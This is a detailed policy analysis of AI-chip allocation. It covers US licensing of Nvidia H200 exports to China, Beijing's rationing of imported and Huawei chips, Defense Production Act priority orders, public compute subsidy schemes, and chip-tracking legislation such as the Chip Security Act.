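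Mast raised a more specific concern about the companies that Nvidia named as possible installers. According to Dhar's *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military*, reporters found empty offices at the addresses of two of them, yet Nvidia and AMD described the risk of diversion as low in every application. BIS requires exporters to submit the buyer's procedures for keeping out unauthorised remote users, so it relies partly on the buyer to police itself.

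Critics also accuse the administration of rushing. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) reports that in January Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told officials drafting the export terms that he had met Trump and that "He wants this to go fast". The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its rule five weeks after Trump's announcement and made it effective on publication, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). But Nvidia says the licensing process lasted more than half a year and the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes", according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

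Teter told the committee in December 2026 that the Commerce Department had shared drafts of those conditions with Nvidia, and that Nvidia had asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others for comments and passed them on to officials. Commerce answered that agencies have long discussed conditions with applicants, which is true of the ordinary licensing process described earlier. Inviting edits from the Chinese customers the conditions are supposed to restrain is harder to defend, although Khaleej Times reports that nobody has established whether officials accepted any of them.

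The criteria for choosing buyers remain unclear. The January rule sets out what exporters must certify but not how officials should choose among buyers who meet the requirements. Axios asked Commerce and the White House what the security terms would be, and neither answered (*GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam*, 2026). FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, described the handling of the H200 as part of a pattern of uncertainty over export controls. A company in Alibaba's position could not have predicted that it would get 8% of its request while Baidu got all of its own.

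Commerce replies that several departments review each licence and that the January rule imposes significant extra security requirements. Kessler's main argument for the policy was that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger warned, in The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026), that the chips would "supercharge" China's military modernisation. Deliveries have been so small that there is almost no evidence for either claim.

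### The AI Overwatch Act

Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act on 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump's announcement. The bill would treat chip exports to China and other adversaries much like arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before licensing any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees would then have 30 days to review the licence and potentially block it, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026). The version that Mast's committee approved in January 2026 would also ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

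Congress would need to pass a joint resolution to block a licence, and the president could veto it. Congress has a similar power over arms sales and has never stopped a sale that way. The committee already received H200 licensing data from BIS in confidence, so the bill's main effect would probably be to give it a set period in which to object before exporters could ship.

The act's best chance of becoming law is the annual defence bill. Congressional leaders agreed on 3 December to include the act in the bill's final text, but neither chamber had passed that text by 5 December. The 30-day review's survival will depend on the wording of the final text.

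## How China allocates imported and domestic chips

Chips that the United States has licensed for China also need the Chinese government's permission to enter the mainland, so a buyer gets the smaller of the quantities the two governments allow. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the United States had cleared ByteDance to buy up to 100,000 H200s and that about 10,000 had reached it on the mainland. A larger American licence would not have brought it more. The Chinese government also influences who gets chips made in China, which are scarce too.

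### From the H20 to the Hong Kong stockpile

Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to answer questions about the H20's security (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The United States had agreed to license the chip again only that month. In August, Beijing told companies to stop buying it. Nvidia halted production, and about 700,000 H20s sat idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*.

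Officials were slower to decide about the H200. They held emergency meetings after Trump's announcement in December and considered making companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the industry ministry asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many chips they wanted and for what (Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*). In January 2026 customs officers told shipping agents that H200s could not enter, and Reuters reported that officials had told companies to buy them only when necessary. Two weeks later the government approved several hundred thousand, mainly for three internet companies, according to The Straits Times' *China gives green light to importing first batch of Nvidia’s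 H200*. PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* relays reports of another approval in March.

China has received few of the Nvidia H200 chips that the US cleared for sale. In May, companies with American clearance held off buying after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. In July, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities to train models, but should favour Chinese chips for running them. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000. In August, ByteDance and Tencent received their first 10,000 each. Beijing wanted most of the rest kept in Hong Kong, which has its own customs border but lacks the data centres to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. The NDRC decides on each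 purchase separately. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report that also covers the July guidance.

Almost all of this information comes from unnamed sources, and the Chinese ministries rarely comment. Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report behind the August account (Reuters' *Nvidia H200 chips reach China in small shipments, FT reports*). The evidence that few chips arrived is firmer, because it includes Kessler's public testimony to Congress in July (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The January report of several hundred thousand approvals is hard to reconcile with that evidence. Officials may have attached conditions or changed their minds, or the sources may have been wrong.

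The restrictions have made an import permit very valuable. By the end of October, a mainland seller was asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one person who spoke to Reuters. At Nvidia's reported asking price of $27,000 each, the eight chips would cost $216,000. If the rest of the server costs $100,000, permission to import is worth about $73,000 a chip. The true figure is probably lower, since the seller's price also covers the risk of smuggling, and it would fall if Beijing let more chips in. But it is far above the roughly $6,750 per chip that Washington collects, and most of it goes to the few companies that Beijing lets import.

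### Beijing's likely aims

One aim is to keep customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, judging by the proposal to tie imports to domestic purchases and the instruction to use Chinese chips for running models. The Financial Times's sources also said Beijing wanted H200s kept off the mainland to help domestic chipmakers grow.

ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов* gives forecasts by the research firm Bernstein that help to measure this protection. If China allowed imports of Nvidia's H200 chip, Nvidia would have 30% to 35% of the Chinese AI chip market by value in 2026, and Huawei would have 45% to 48%. Without the H200, Nvidia would have 8% and Huawei 55% to 60%.

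Huawei's share could rise by about this much without any increase in its sales if the market were about a fifth smaller without the H200. That is plausible, because Huawei already has more orders than it can fill. In a shortage, an import restriction mainly lets a sold-out producer charge more. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that the price of Huawei's Ascend 950PR has risen by about 20%. In the longer term, Huawei gains from software, because customers who optimise their models for its chips and programming tools, as DeepSeek did with V4, have less reason to return to Nvidia once chips are plentiful.

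Beijing also wants to deny Washington leverage. In January Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading council, to adopt "extraordinary measures" to develop core technologies and end foreign chokeholds. Buckley and Barnes quote the official text in *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal*, so this is the best public evidence of motive. The other evidence is less certain because it comes from unnamed people in a Wall Street Journal report, summarised in 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*. They said that senior officials, including Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, were insulted by Howard Lutnick's remarks about keeping China dependent on Nvidia's "fourth best" product. They also said that regulators then privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips while raising security concerns in public, and that Ding warned large AI users that anyone who refused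 domestic chips was a traitor.

The security worry may still be partly real. Engadget reports that officials feared hidden vulnerabilities because the H200 has to pass through the United States. A January Bloomberg report, relayed by SoylentNews, said Beijing planned to allow H200s for commercial use but bar them from the military, sensitive agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies. A government interested only in protecting Huawei would have had no reason to single out these users.

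Beijing has to weigh these aims against its AI companies' need for computing power. The restrictions hurt these companies less because they also rent computing power abroad and use smuggled Nvidia chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that these sources supply 24% and 22% of their computing power, respectively, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*.

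### Supply and demand counted in chips

Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, including about 750,000 from its new Ascend 950 series, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. The 1.5 million would be twice its 2025 total but still well below demand. Huawei shipped 572,000 in the first half, so it would need to ship about 930,000 in the second half to meet its forecast.

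Estimates for the whole industry are much less well supported. 钛媒体's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a column in a Chinese technology publication, puts the 2026 supply of domestic AI chips at 2.6 million and demand at 4.2 million, leaving 38% of demand unmet. It cites few sources. It says Huawei gets 43% of the best production line at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, but its wafer numbers for Huawei equal 21% of that line's planned capacity. Even 43% of 2.6 million would be 1.1 million chips, well short of Huawei's own expectation.

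The column gives a ceiling of 500,000 chips a year from the same line for Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, but no chip count for Alibaba or Baidu. Bernstein valued China's AI chip market at about $20.4 billion in 2025. Huawei and Nvidia each had about 40%, Cambricon 4%, and the chip units of Alibaba and Baidu 3% each, or roughly $600 million apiece. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in the autumn that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)).

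SMIC is the main constraint on the supply of Chinese chips. It cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it repeats steps with older ones, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Chinese manufacturers plan to raise their output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. According to a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that production capacity would hold back Chinese chips through 2028 and that the shortage would probably ease in about five years.

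### Supply counted in performance

Huawei's chips do less work than Nvidia's best, so counting units overstates China's computing power by an amount that depends on the conversion rate. OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* reports that Liang equated four Ascend 950s with one Nvidia chip in the leaked transcript. He did not explain how he made the comparison. The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* cites Chinese media as equating one Ascend 950 with one H100, or two with one B200.

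These rates could nearly agree, even though they sound far apart. In one passage, Liang compared Huawei's chip with Nvidia's GB300, which has about 3.5 times the performance of an H100. In another, Liang named only the "B series" as the comparison. The table applies each rate to the 750,000 Ascend 950s that Huawei plans to make.

| Conversion rate | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| One Ascend 950 to one H100 (Chinese media) | 750,000 |
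| Four to one GB300 (transcript) | About 660,000 |
| Four to one B200 (transcript, if "B series" means the B200) | 375,000 |

The Wall Street Journal also gives a four-to-one ratio for Nvidia's top chip, which supports the two higher figures. Training speed also depends on memory and the links between chips, so none of these rates would hold for every task.

The rest of Huawei's output consists of older chips. If they were all Ascend 910Cs, and two 910Cs equal one H100, as Chinese media report, they would add 375,000 H100-equivalents, for a total of between 750,000 and 1.1 million. The H200s in Hong Kong, at 600,000 H100-equivalents, would then equal 53% to 80% of the computing power Huawei produces in the year. By leaving them there, Beijing is giving up the equivalent of at least half a year of Huawei's production.

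Estimates comparing China with the United States vary more. Bernstein puts China's AI computing power in 2025 at 14% of America's, while Del Sozzo and colleagues put Chinese chip makers' production capacity at 5.3% of Nvidia's. These figures measure different things because China's computing power also includes imported chips.

### Who gets the domestic chips

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that the shortage was so acute that Chinese authorities had begun to intervene in how SMIC distributed its output and were trying to put Huawei first (reprinted in Mint as *America's chip restrictions are biting in China*). Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, who worked on export restrictions in the Biden administration, told the Journal that even five times as much Chinese output might not satisfy the domestic market.

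钛媒体 adds that Huawei has a five-year contract for its share. If so, the arrangement is closer to a wartime steel allotment than to a priority rating. The column attributes the division to national priorities, state shareholders and the local governments that co-own SMIC's factories. It also gives a commercial reason, which is that Huawei's engineers helped SMIC make the process work. TSMC likewise favours long-standing customers such as Apple, so some of Huawei's advantage may not come from officials.

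Other chip designers have to wait. According to the column, Huawei could not deliver, so ByteDance bought from Iluvatar CoreX, a small designer that had shipped little more than 10,000 chips.

Huawei in turn rations chips among its customers. DeepSeek wanted 200,000 and was allotted 16,000, or 8%, according to the leaked transcript. Liang argued that China spreads its computing power over too many developers and that three or four would be enough (界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026)). DeepSeek would gain from such a change, but the arithmetic supports his argument. He estimated that training one very large model would take about 200,000 Ascend 950s. Huawei's 750,000, divided equally among 15 developers, would give each 50,000, a quarter of what it would need. Three developers would get 250,000 each. Equal shares work badly when each buyer needs a minimum number of chips, though most companies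 need far fewer than 200,000.

Beijing has also steered demand by reportedly ordering state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch*. Reuters reported that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed. The order guarantees customers for Huawei, but it also increases demand for chips that SMIC cannot make fast enough, so private companies wait longer. In May 2026 the authorities published a list of "secure and reliable" AI chips. The list omitted Baidu's chip unit because the unit had relied mainly on Samsung's factories, according to 钛媒体, which cites The Information.

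Start-ups with little money depend more on local governments, which issue compute vouchers that pay part of the cost of renting a data centre's chips. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that at least 17 cities had promised vouchers, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) in vouchers in July 2025. That would rent about 3,600 H100s for a year at $2.65 an hour each, less than a fifth of the computing power that DeepSeek reportedly has. Vouchers don't increase the supply of chips, so in a shortage they mostly help their holders outbid other small customers, and some of the money goes to data-centre owners as higher rents.

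### China's own export licences

China is also preparing to license its companies' exports of AI technology. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported. The draft would cover running a restricted model on overseas servers, but not foreign customers' use of it through a website or app. It exempts technology that developers have already made public.

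## Priority orders and subsidised compute at home

China steers chip output towards Huawei and helps start-ups pay for computing power. An American president can require suppliers to fill chosen customers' orders first, although no president has publicly used this power to ration compute. The United States, Britain and the European Union give researchers free computing time, and India pays part of the cost.

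### Rated orders and the allocation power

The Defense Production Act of 1950 carried the wartime priority ratings into peacetime. Its Title I lets the president require companies to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and fill them before any others. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary.

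BIS also runs most of the priority system. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker 2021) describes its two ratings. Suppliers must fill DO orders before ordinary commercial ones, and DX orders before both. DX orders need approval from the Defense Secretary or his deputy. A contractor passes its rating on to its subcontractors. The Pentagon places about 300,000 DO orders a year, all with equal priority, so the rating cannot determine which of two DO orders comes first.

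A company must accept a rated order even if it has already promised to deliver other orders. It may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, a rule reproduced in FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*. By default, a company may refuse an order for something it does not supply. Baker finds the Act unclear on whether the government can override such a refusal and make a company produce something new.

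Allocation goes further, because officials can decide how much each use receives. The Commerce Department's rules, in eCFR's *Allocation Actions*, reserve it for when ratings would fail to meet defence needs or would severely disrupt the economy. Officials can tell a company to set capacity aside for future rated orders, direct it to change what it makes, or cap the quantity a particular use can receive. Such a cap resembles the steel allotments of 1943. To control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the Commerce Secretary must also find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that officials could not otherwise meet defence needs without causing appreciable hardship. The president must approve the finding.

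### What the government did in the pandemic

The Trump administration used ratings 18 times in 2020 to send raw materials to makers of vaccines and treatments, according to Baker. The Biden administration used them to help Merck produce Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Trump also invoked the Act to make General Motors build ventilators, but the company worked with an existing ventilator maker, which left open the legal question about new products.

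The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the allocation power in April 2020. Its rule, *Prioritization and Allocation of Certain Scarce or Threatened Health and Medical Resources* (2020), banned the export of five types of protective equipment without the agency's approval. Crowell & Moring's *FEMA Allocates Certain Scarce PPE for Domestic Use and Restricts Exports* (2020) explains that customs officers held outgoing shipments while FEMA decided whether to return them to the domestic market, buy them with a rated order or let them leave. Baker overlooks this rule in stating that the government appeared not to have used the power since the Korean War, except to earmark civilian aircraft for emergencies. But the rule did not determine which American hospital got the masks, just as the GAIN AI Act's right of first refusal would not have determined which American company got the chips.

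None of these cases involved compute. President Biden ordered AI developers to report on their training and safety tests, but he did so under a different part of the Act, Title VII. The government has since rescinded the order.

### The disputes over Anthropic and Nvidia

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) argues that the law's reach depends on what the government demands. The government could clearly buy Anthropic's ordinary service and get priority over other customers.

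A demand for Claude without the usage restrictions is harder to classify. The government could argue that it wants the same model under a different contract, and that the allocation power lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of its service and that it sells no unrestricted version, so the government would be ordering a new product. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government. Forcing Anthropic to retrain the model would be much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks more like a new product and the order might violate the company's freedom of speech.

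An order for chips or server time would avoid most of this argument, since Nvidia and the cloud companies already sell both.

In November, the *Washington Post* reported that Hegseth and other officials had discussed using the Act to press Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang. One official told the paper that the government could cut Nvidia's profits by making it shift production to military projects. The Pentagon told Newsweek that the discussions "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said that the law did not support tying Nvidia up in government contracts and that restricting its exports would have given officials more leverage (The Daily Beast, *Leak Reveals Pentagon Pete's Wild Plan to Reinstate Sex-Mad CEO*).

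Congress may narrow the president's discretion. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). That limit would be weak because the president declares national emergencies himself. A stricter provision, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would limit his control of a material's civilian distribution to a year, plus 180 days if he tells Congress that defence requires it. Since new chip factories take years to build, the power could lapse before a shortage ended. Most of the existing Act was due to expire on 30 September, but agencies still rely on it. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), due for publication on 4 December, sets up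 rated orders for energy under Title I.

### What a rated order for chips would do to other customers

Suppose Nvidia can deliver 100,000 chips a quarter and has already sold them all at $30,000 each. The Pentagon then places a rated order for 10,000, due next quarter. The Energy Department's version of the scheduling rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), requires a supplier to reschedule other orders only if it cannot otherwise meet the delivery date. Nobody would have to wait if Nvidia had spare capacity, but because its factories are full, it must take the 10,000 chips from other customers' orders, and it would largely choose which customers wait.

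If Nvidia spread the loss evenly, each customer would receive 90% of its order that quarter. It might instead protect its largest customers and leave a small one with nothing. Every later delivery would be about nine days (a tenth of a quarter) late until the factories could catch up. Customers could not sue Nvidia for the delay, because the Act protects companies that comply with it from contract claims. The Pentagon would also capture the scarcity rent on each chip it took.

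A large cloud company could tolerate a single order of this size, but a firm that needed a few chips urgently could face serious problems. Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, cites a warning in a federal audit report that priority orders could delay a maker of life-saving medical equipment.

American priority ratings do not normally bind factories abroad, so the Pentagon could claim chips that TSMC had delivered to Nvidia but could not easily change the order of TSMC's production in Taiwan. It would have more influence over TSMC's Arizona factory, which already makes 4-nanometre chips. An order for cloud capacity would work faster because the machines are already running, but the provider would have to take them away from other users.

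Dodge proposes using the Act to supply a public cloud for researchers. The government would buy the chips with the Act's fund and use a priority rating to get them sooner. Congress put $588 million into the fund in fiscal 2024, enough for about 23,500 H100s at $25,000 each, although the fund also has to pay for other defence needs. Dodge accepts that the purchase could displace important private uses in the short run.

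### Public computing schemes

Public schemes usually lower the price of compute for selected users instead of giving them legal priority. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) justifies these subsidies with the economics of public goods. A university that discovers a useful material cannot charge everybody who benefits, so its budget doesn't reflect the full value of its research.

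| Scheme | Price to users | Selection | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot | Free | Review of proposals | About 5,000 H100-equivalents |
| IndiaAI Mission | Under 100 rupees ($1.15) per chip-hour in early 2025 | Applications, with a separate competition for model developers | About 34,000 chips of several types by mid-2025 |
| UK AI Research Resource | Free | Review of applications | 5,448 Nvidia GH200s in its largest machine |
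| EuroHPC, the EU's shared supercomputers | Free | Review of applications | About €7 billion for 2021–27 |

Congress gave NAIRR $30 million for fiscal 2026, a year in which the largest technology companies plan to invest about $690 billion in AI. CNAS calculates that this is roughly $23,000 of private money for each public dollar. At the May 2026 rent of $2.65 an hour, $30 million would rent only about 1,290 H100s for a year, and renting 5,000 would cost about $116 million. The pilot is larger than its funding alone would allow because it also uses government supercomputers and donations from companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. It therefore depends on companies that give up more revenue by donating as rents rise.

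Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, has slightly more computing power than the whole American pilot. EuroHPC admits academics, public bodies and companies, but companies must publish their results. The EU planned to triple EuroHPC's AI capacity with nine new supercomputers. Nagar and Eaves doubt that this will close Europe's gap with the United States.

Private data centres bid to supply most of the chips in India's scheme, and the government pays up to 40% of the cost for start-ups, researchers and students. The price of under 100 rupees is an average that includes weaker chips, so it is not directly comparable with the $1.95 an hour for an H100 on a one-year contract in May 2025. By the spring of 2025 the government had received more than 500 proposals to build Indian AI models, and by the end of May it had chosen four developers.

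A large number of applications is weaker evidence of need when computing time is free, because applicants lose little by asking for too much. The main public figures cover chips and budgets and provide little information about results. A useful evaluation would compare successful applicants with similar ones who were turned down.

### Committees, lotteries, queues and flat subsidies

An expert committee can favour research that the market undervalues and reject projects that don't need AI chips. But it is slow and tends to favour well-known institutions with staff who write good proposals. Applicants exaggerate what they can deliver to win approval. AI models also make polished proposals easier to write, so polish is a worse guide to quality.

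A lottery gives a small college the same chance as a famous one. If a scheme can serve a third of its applicants, an applicant who splits one project into three separate entries raises the chance of winning at least once from 33% to about 70%, so officials have to check for linked applications. If everybody did this, the advantage would disappear and officials would have three times as many forms to read. It works better for reviewers to discard weak proposals and then draw lots among the rest, as the Swiss National Science Foundation does for research grants that reviewers cannot separate on quality. Random selection also makes the scheme easy to evaluate, because the losers are a fair comparison group.

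First come, first served needs the least judgement and suits small requests, such as a student's test run. It favours people who hear about the scheme early and can apply at once, and encourages them to reserve time before they know whether they will need it. Officials can limit this by cancelling unused reservations.

India's flat subsidy serves anyone who qualifies and can pay the remaining share. Users still pay part of the price, so they have a reason not to waste chips, but the poorest cannot afford it and some of the money goes to firms that would have bought the same computing time anyway. A start-up could also resell subsidised hours at the market price, so the government has to monitor who uses them. Chinese cities' compute vouchers create the same incentive to resell.

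### Whether subsidies only raise the price

Critics object that subsidies cannot create more chips when factories are full. In the earlier example, 100 chips sell for $30,000 each. A, which values them at $50,000, buys 60, and B, which values them at $30,000, buys 40. C, here a university, can pay only $10,000 per chip and gets none.

If the government pays 40% of B's bill, B can bid up to $50,000, because its own share would still be $30,000. A and B together want 120 chips, so the price rises to $50,000. If each still buys the same number of chips as before, the government spends $800,000, A pays an extra $1.2 million, and the seller receives the combined $2 million.

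If the government instead pays C $20,000 towards each chip, so that C can slightly outbid B, C gets 40 chips and B gets none. This also costs about $800,000, and the price barely changes. The subsidy is worthwhile if C's research benefits other people by more than $20,000 a chip, the difference between the two bids. A subsidy therefore does more good when it goes to buyers whom the price has shut out than when it goes to firms that are already buying.

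Public schemes are currently too small to have much effect on world prices. NAIRR's 5,000 H100-equivalents are about 0.1% of the 4.3 million H100s and H200s that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. The objection would matter more if governments bought hundreds of thousands of chips during a shortage.

Rising prices already reduce how much computing power subsidy schemes can rent. NAIRR's $30 million would have bought 15.4 million H100-hours at the May 2025 rent but only 11.3 million a year later, 26% fewer. A government that owns its machines, as Britain does, avoids this loss until it has to replace them.

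## Concentrated supply, chip tracking and smuggling, 2024 to 2026

Licences, quotas and subsidised computing time all depend on officials knowing who has the chips and being able to stop their transfer to others. Supporters of controls argue that this is easier with AI chips than with the oil and metals that governments rationed in the past, because only a few firms make the chips. This is largely true of new chips, but officials find it much harder to follow a chip after its first sale. In October 2026 a server that cost about $600,000 abroad reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China.

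### The case that compute is easy to govern

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names four properties that make compute a good target for regulators. Outsiders can detect it, sellers can exclude buyers from it and officials can quantify it, three points Ansari also makes. The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. TSMC dominates fabrication, Nvidia has more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, and ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The paper rates compute high on all four properties, and data, algorithms and skilled staff high on none.

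*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the civilian goods that nuclear exporters control because of their military uses.

These comparisons explain why a regulator would rather control chips than algorithms. Compared with earlier rationing, the advantage of chips is narrower.

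| Property | AI chips | Oil in the 1970s | Steel, copper and aluminium in 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Large data centres are, small groups of chips are not | Millions of drivers and firms burn it | Factories are visible, hoarded stock is not |
| Excludable | Sellers can refuse a buyer, but resale can undo the refusal | Stations served whoever queued | Mills delivered against allotment numbers |
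| Quantifiable | In TPP, which leaves out memory | In barrels | In tons |
| Made by few firms | One to three at many steps | Many producers in many countries | More mills than there are chipmakers, all reporting to one board |

Barrels and tons are, if anything, easier to count than TPP, and the War Production Board already excluded buyers who had no allotment. Chips differ from earlier rationed goods mainly in how few firms make them and how long they last. Officials could learn about nearly every advanced chip made outside China by questioning TSMC, the chip designers and the three memory makers. A chip also works for years and belongs to equipment with a serial number, so an investigator can identify it long after the sale, whereas one litre of petrol looks like any other and is gone once burned.

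Chips are much easier to hide than oil of the same value, though. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips weighs about 1,500 kilograms. If each chip costs $75,000, as in a $600,000 server with eight of them, the rack is worth $5.4 million, or about $3,600 a kilogram. Crude oil at $12 a barrel was worth about 9 cents a kilogram.

### Which objections to rationing remain

Supply is concentrated in a handful of companies that know how many chips they made and to whom they first sold them. For supply, this largely answers the standard objection that officials know too little, but it does little to reveal which buyers need the chips most. Exporters asked to sell China 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs, and officials cannot use factory data to tell the genuine requests from the inflated ones.

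Concentrated supply also weakens the objection that rationing breeds black markets, but only at the point of production. Export officials can start with a few factories, whereas federal marshals had to police individual petrol stations in 1979. Once the chips leave those factories, they pass through server assemblers, distributors and data-centre companies in many countries, and the incentive to divert them grows as controls tighten.

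Buyers can also stay within the law by switching to goods that the rules don't cover, as they did with the H20. Concentrated supply does not help here, because both the seller and the buyer are complying. Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, citing a Financial Times report. They have also ordered more than six million of the RTX Pro 5500, a new card that meets the export rules. That is at least twice as many as Nvidia could reportedly make in 2027. The card is a poor substitute for the B300 for training large models, because the B300 has 3.4 times the memory and 5.7 times the memory bandwidth. Buyers may have ordered so many because they expected to receive only a small fraction.

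### What concentration costs

Regulators who depend on a few chip firms also rely on those firms for information. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposals for tracking chips "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports tracking, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that it was feasible. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview. Foster said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Nvidia now requires some customers to use tracking software, which supports his account.

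A dominant seller also keeps most of the benefit of any rule it wins, so it gains more from lobbying than a firm with thousands of competitors would. Nvidia, for example, lobbied against the GAIN AI Act and had access to drafts of the H200 licence conditions. Oil companies and refiners also won special treatment in the 1970s, but officials then could compare the claims of many competitors.

Officials can also hand a company powers they would otherwise exercise themselves. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia introduced a list of approved buyers that more than halved the number of authorised customers in Asia. Nvidia does not have to explain why it drops a company from its list, whereas a company that BIS refuses gets reasons and can appeal. Sastry and colleagues count the centralisation of power and leaks of commercial secrets among the main risks of governing compute, and recommend excluding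 small-scale users and reviewing the controls regularly.

Nvidia has mixed incentives to look for diversion. It gets the same price for a server whether the buyer keeps it or diverts it, and none of the black-market premium. Its reasons to look are the threat of penalties and the risk of harsher rules.

### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal for tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relays a committee press release, says the bill would require location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill would not force companies to install location tracking or a remote off-switch.

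*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version of the bill, which would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" and let the Commerce Department choose which kind. Location signals from the chip would qualify, as would periodic audits of the customer's site. Commerce would have a year to impose the requirement and could use only techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law. It could also accept companies' existing security practices and waive some rules that would harm American competitiveness. Manufacturers would have to report credible information that someone had diverted their chips.

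Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that predictable audits give a dishonest owner time to prepare, and says this is why nuclear inspectors arrive at short notice. This is a fair criticism of the minimum the bill allows, but Commerce could choose stricter checks.

Congressional leaders have agreed to include both the act and the AI Overwatch Act in the defence bill, which awaits a final vote. Eastland reports that the bills changed little in the final negotiations and that the act would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

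### Nvidia's software, Malaysia and BIS

Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying the identity and location of chips during BIS audits. The company said the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that staff would keep visiting customers to check that the chips were still there. A hundred thousand is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that the research group Epoch AI has counted worldwide.

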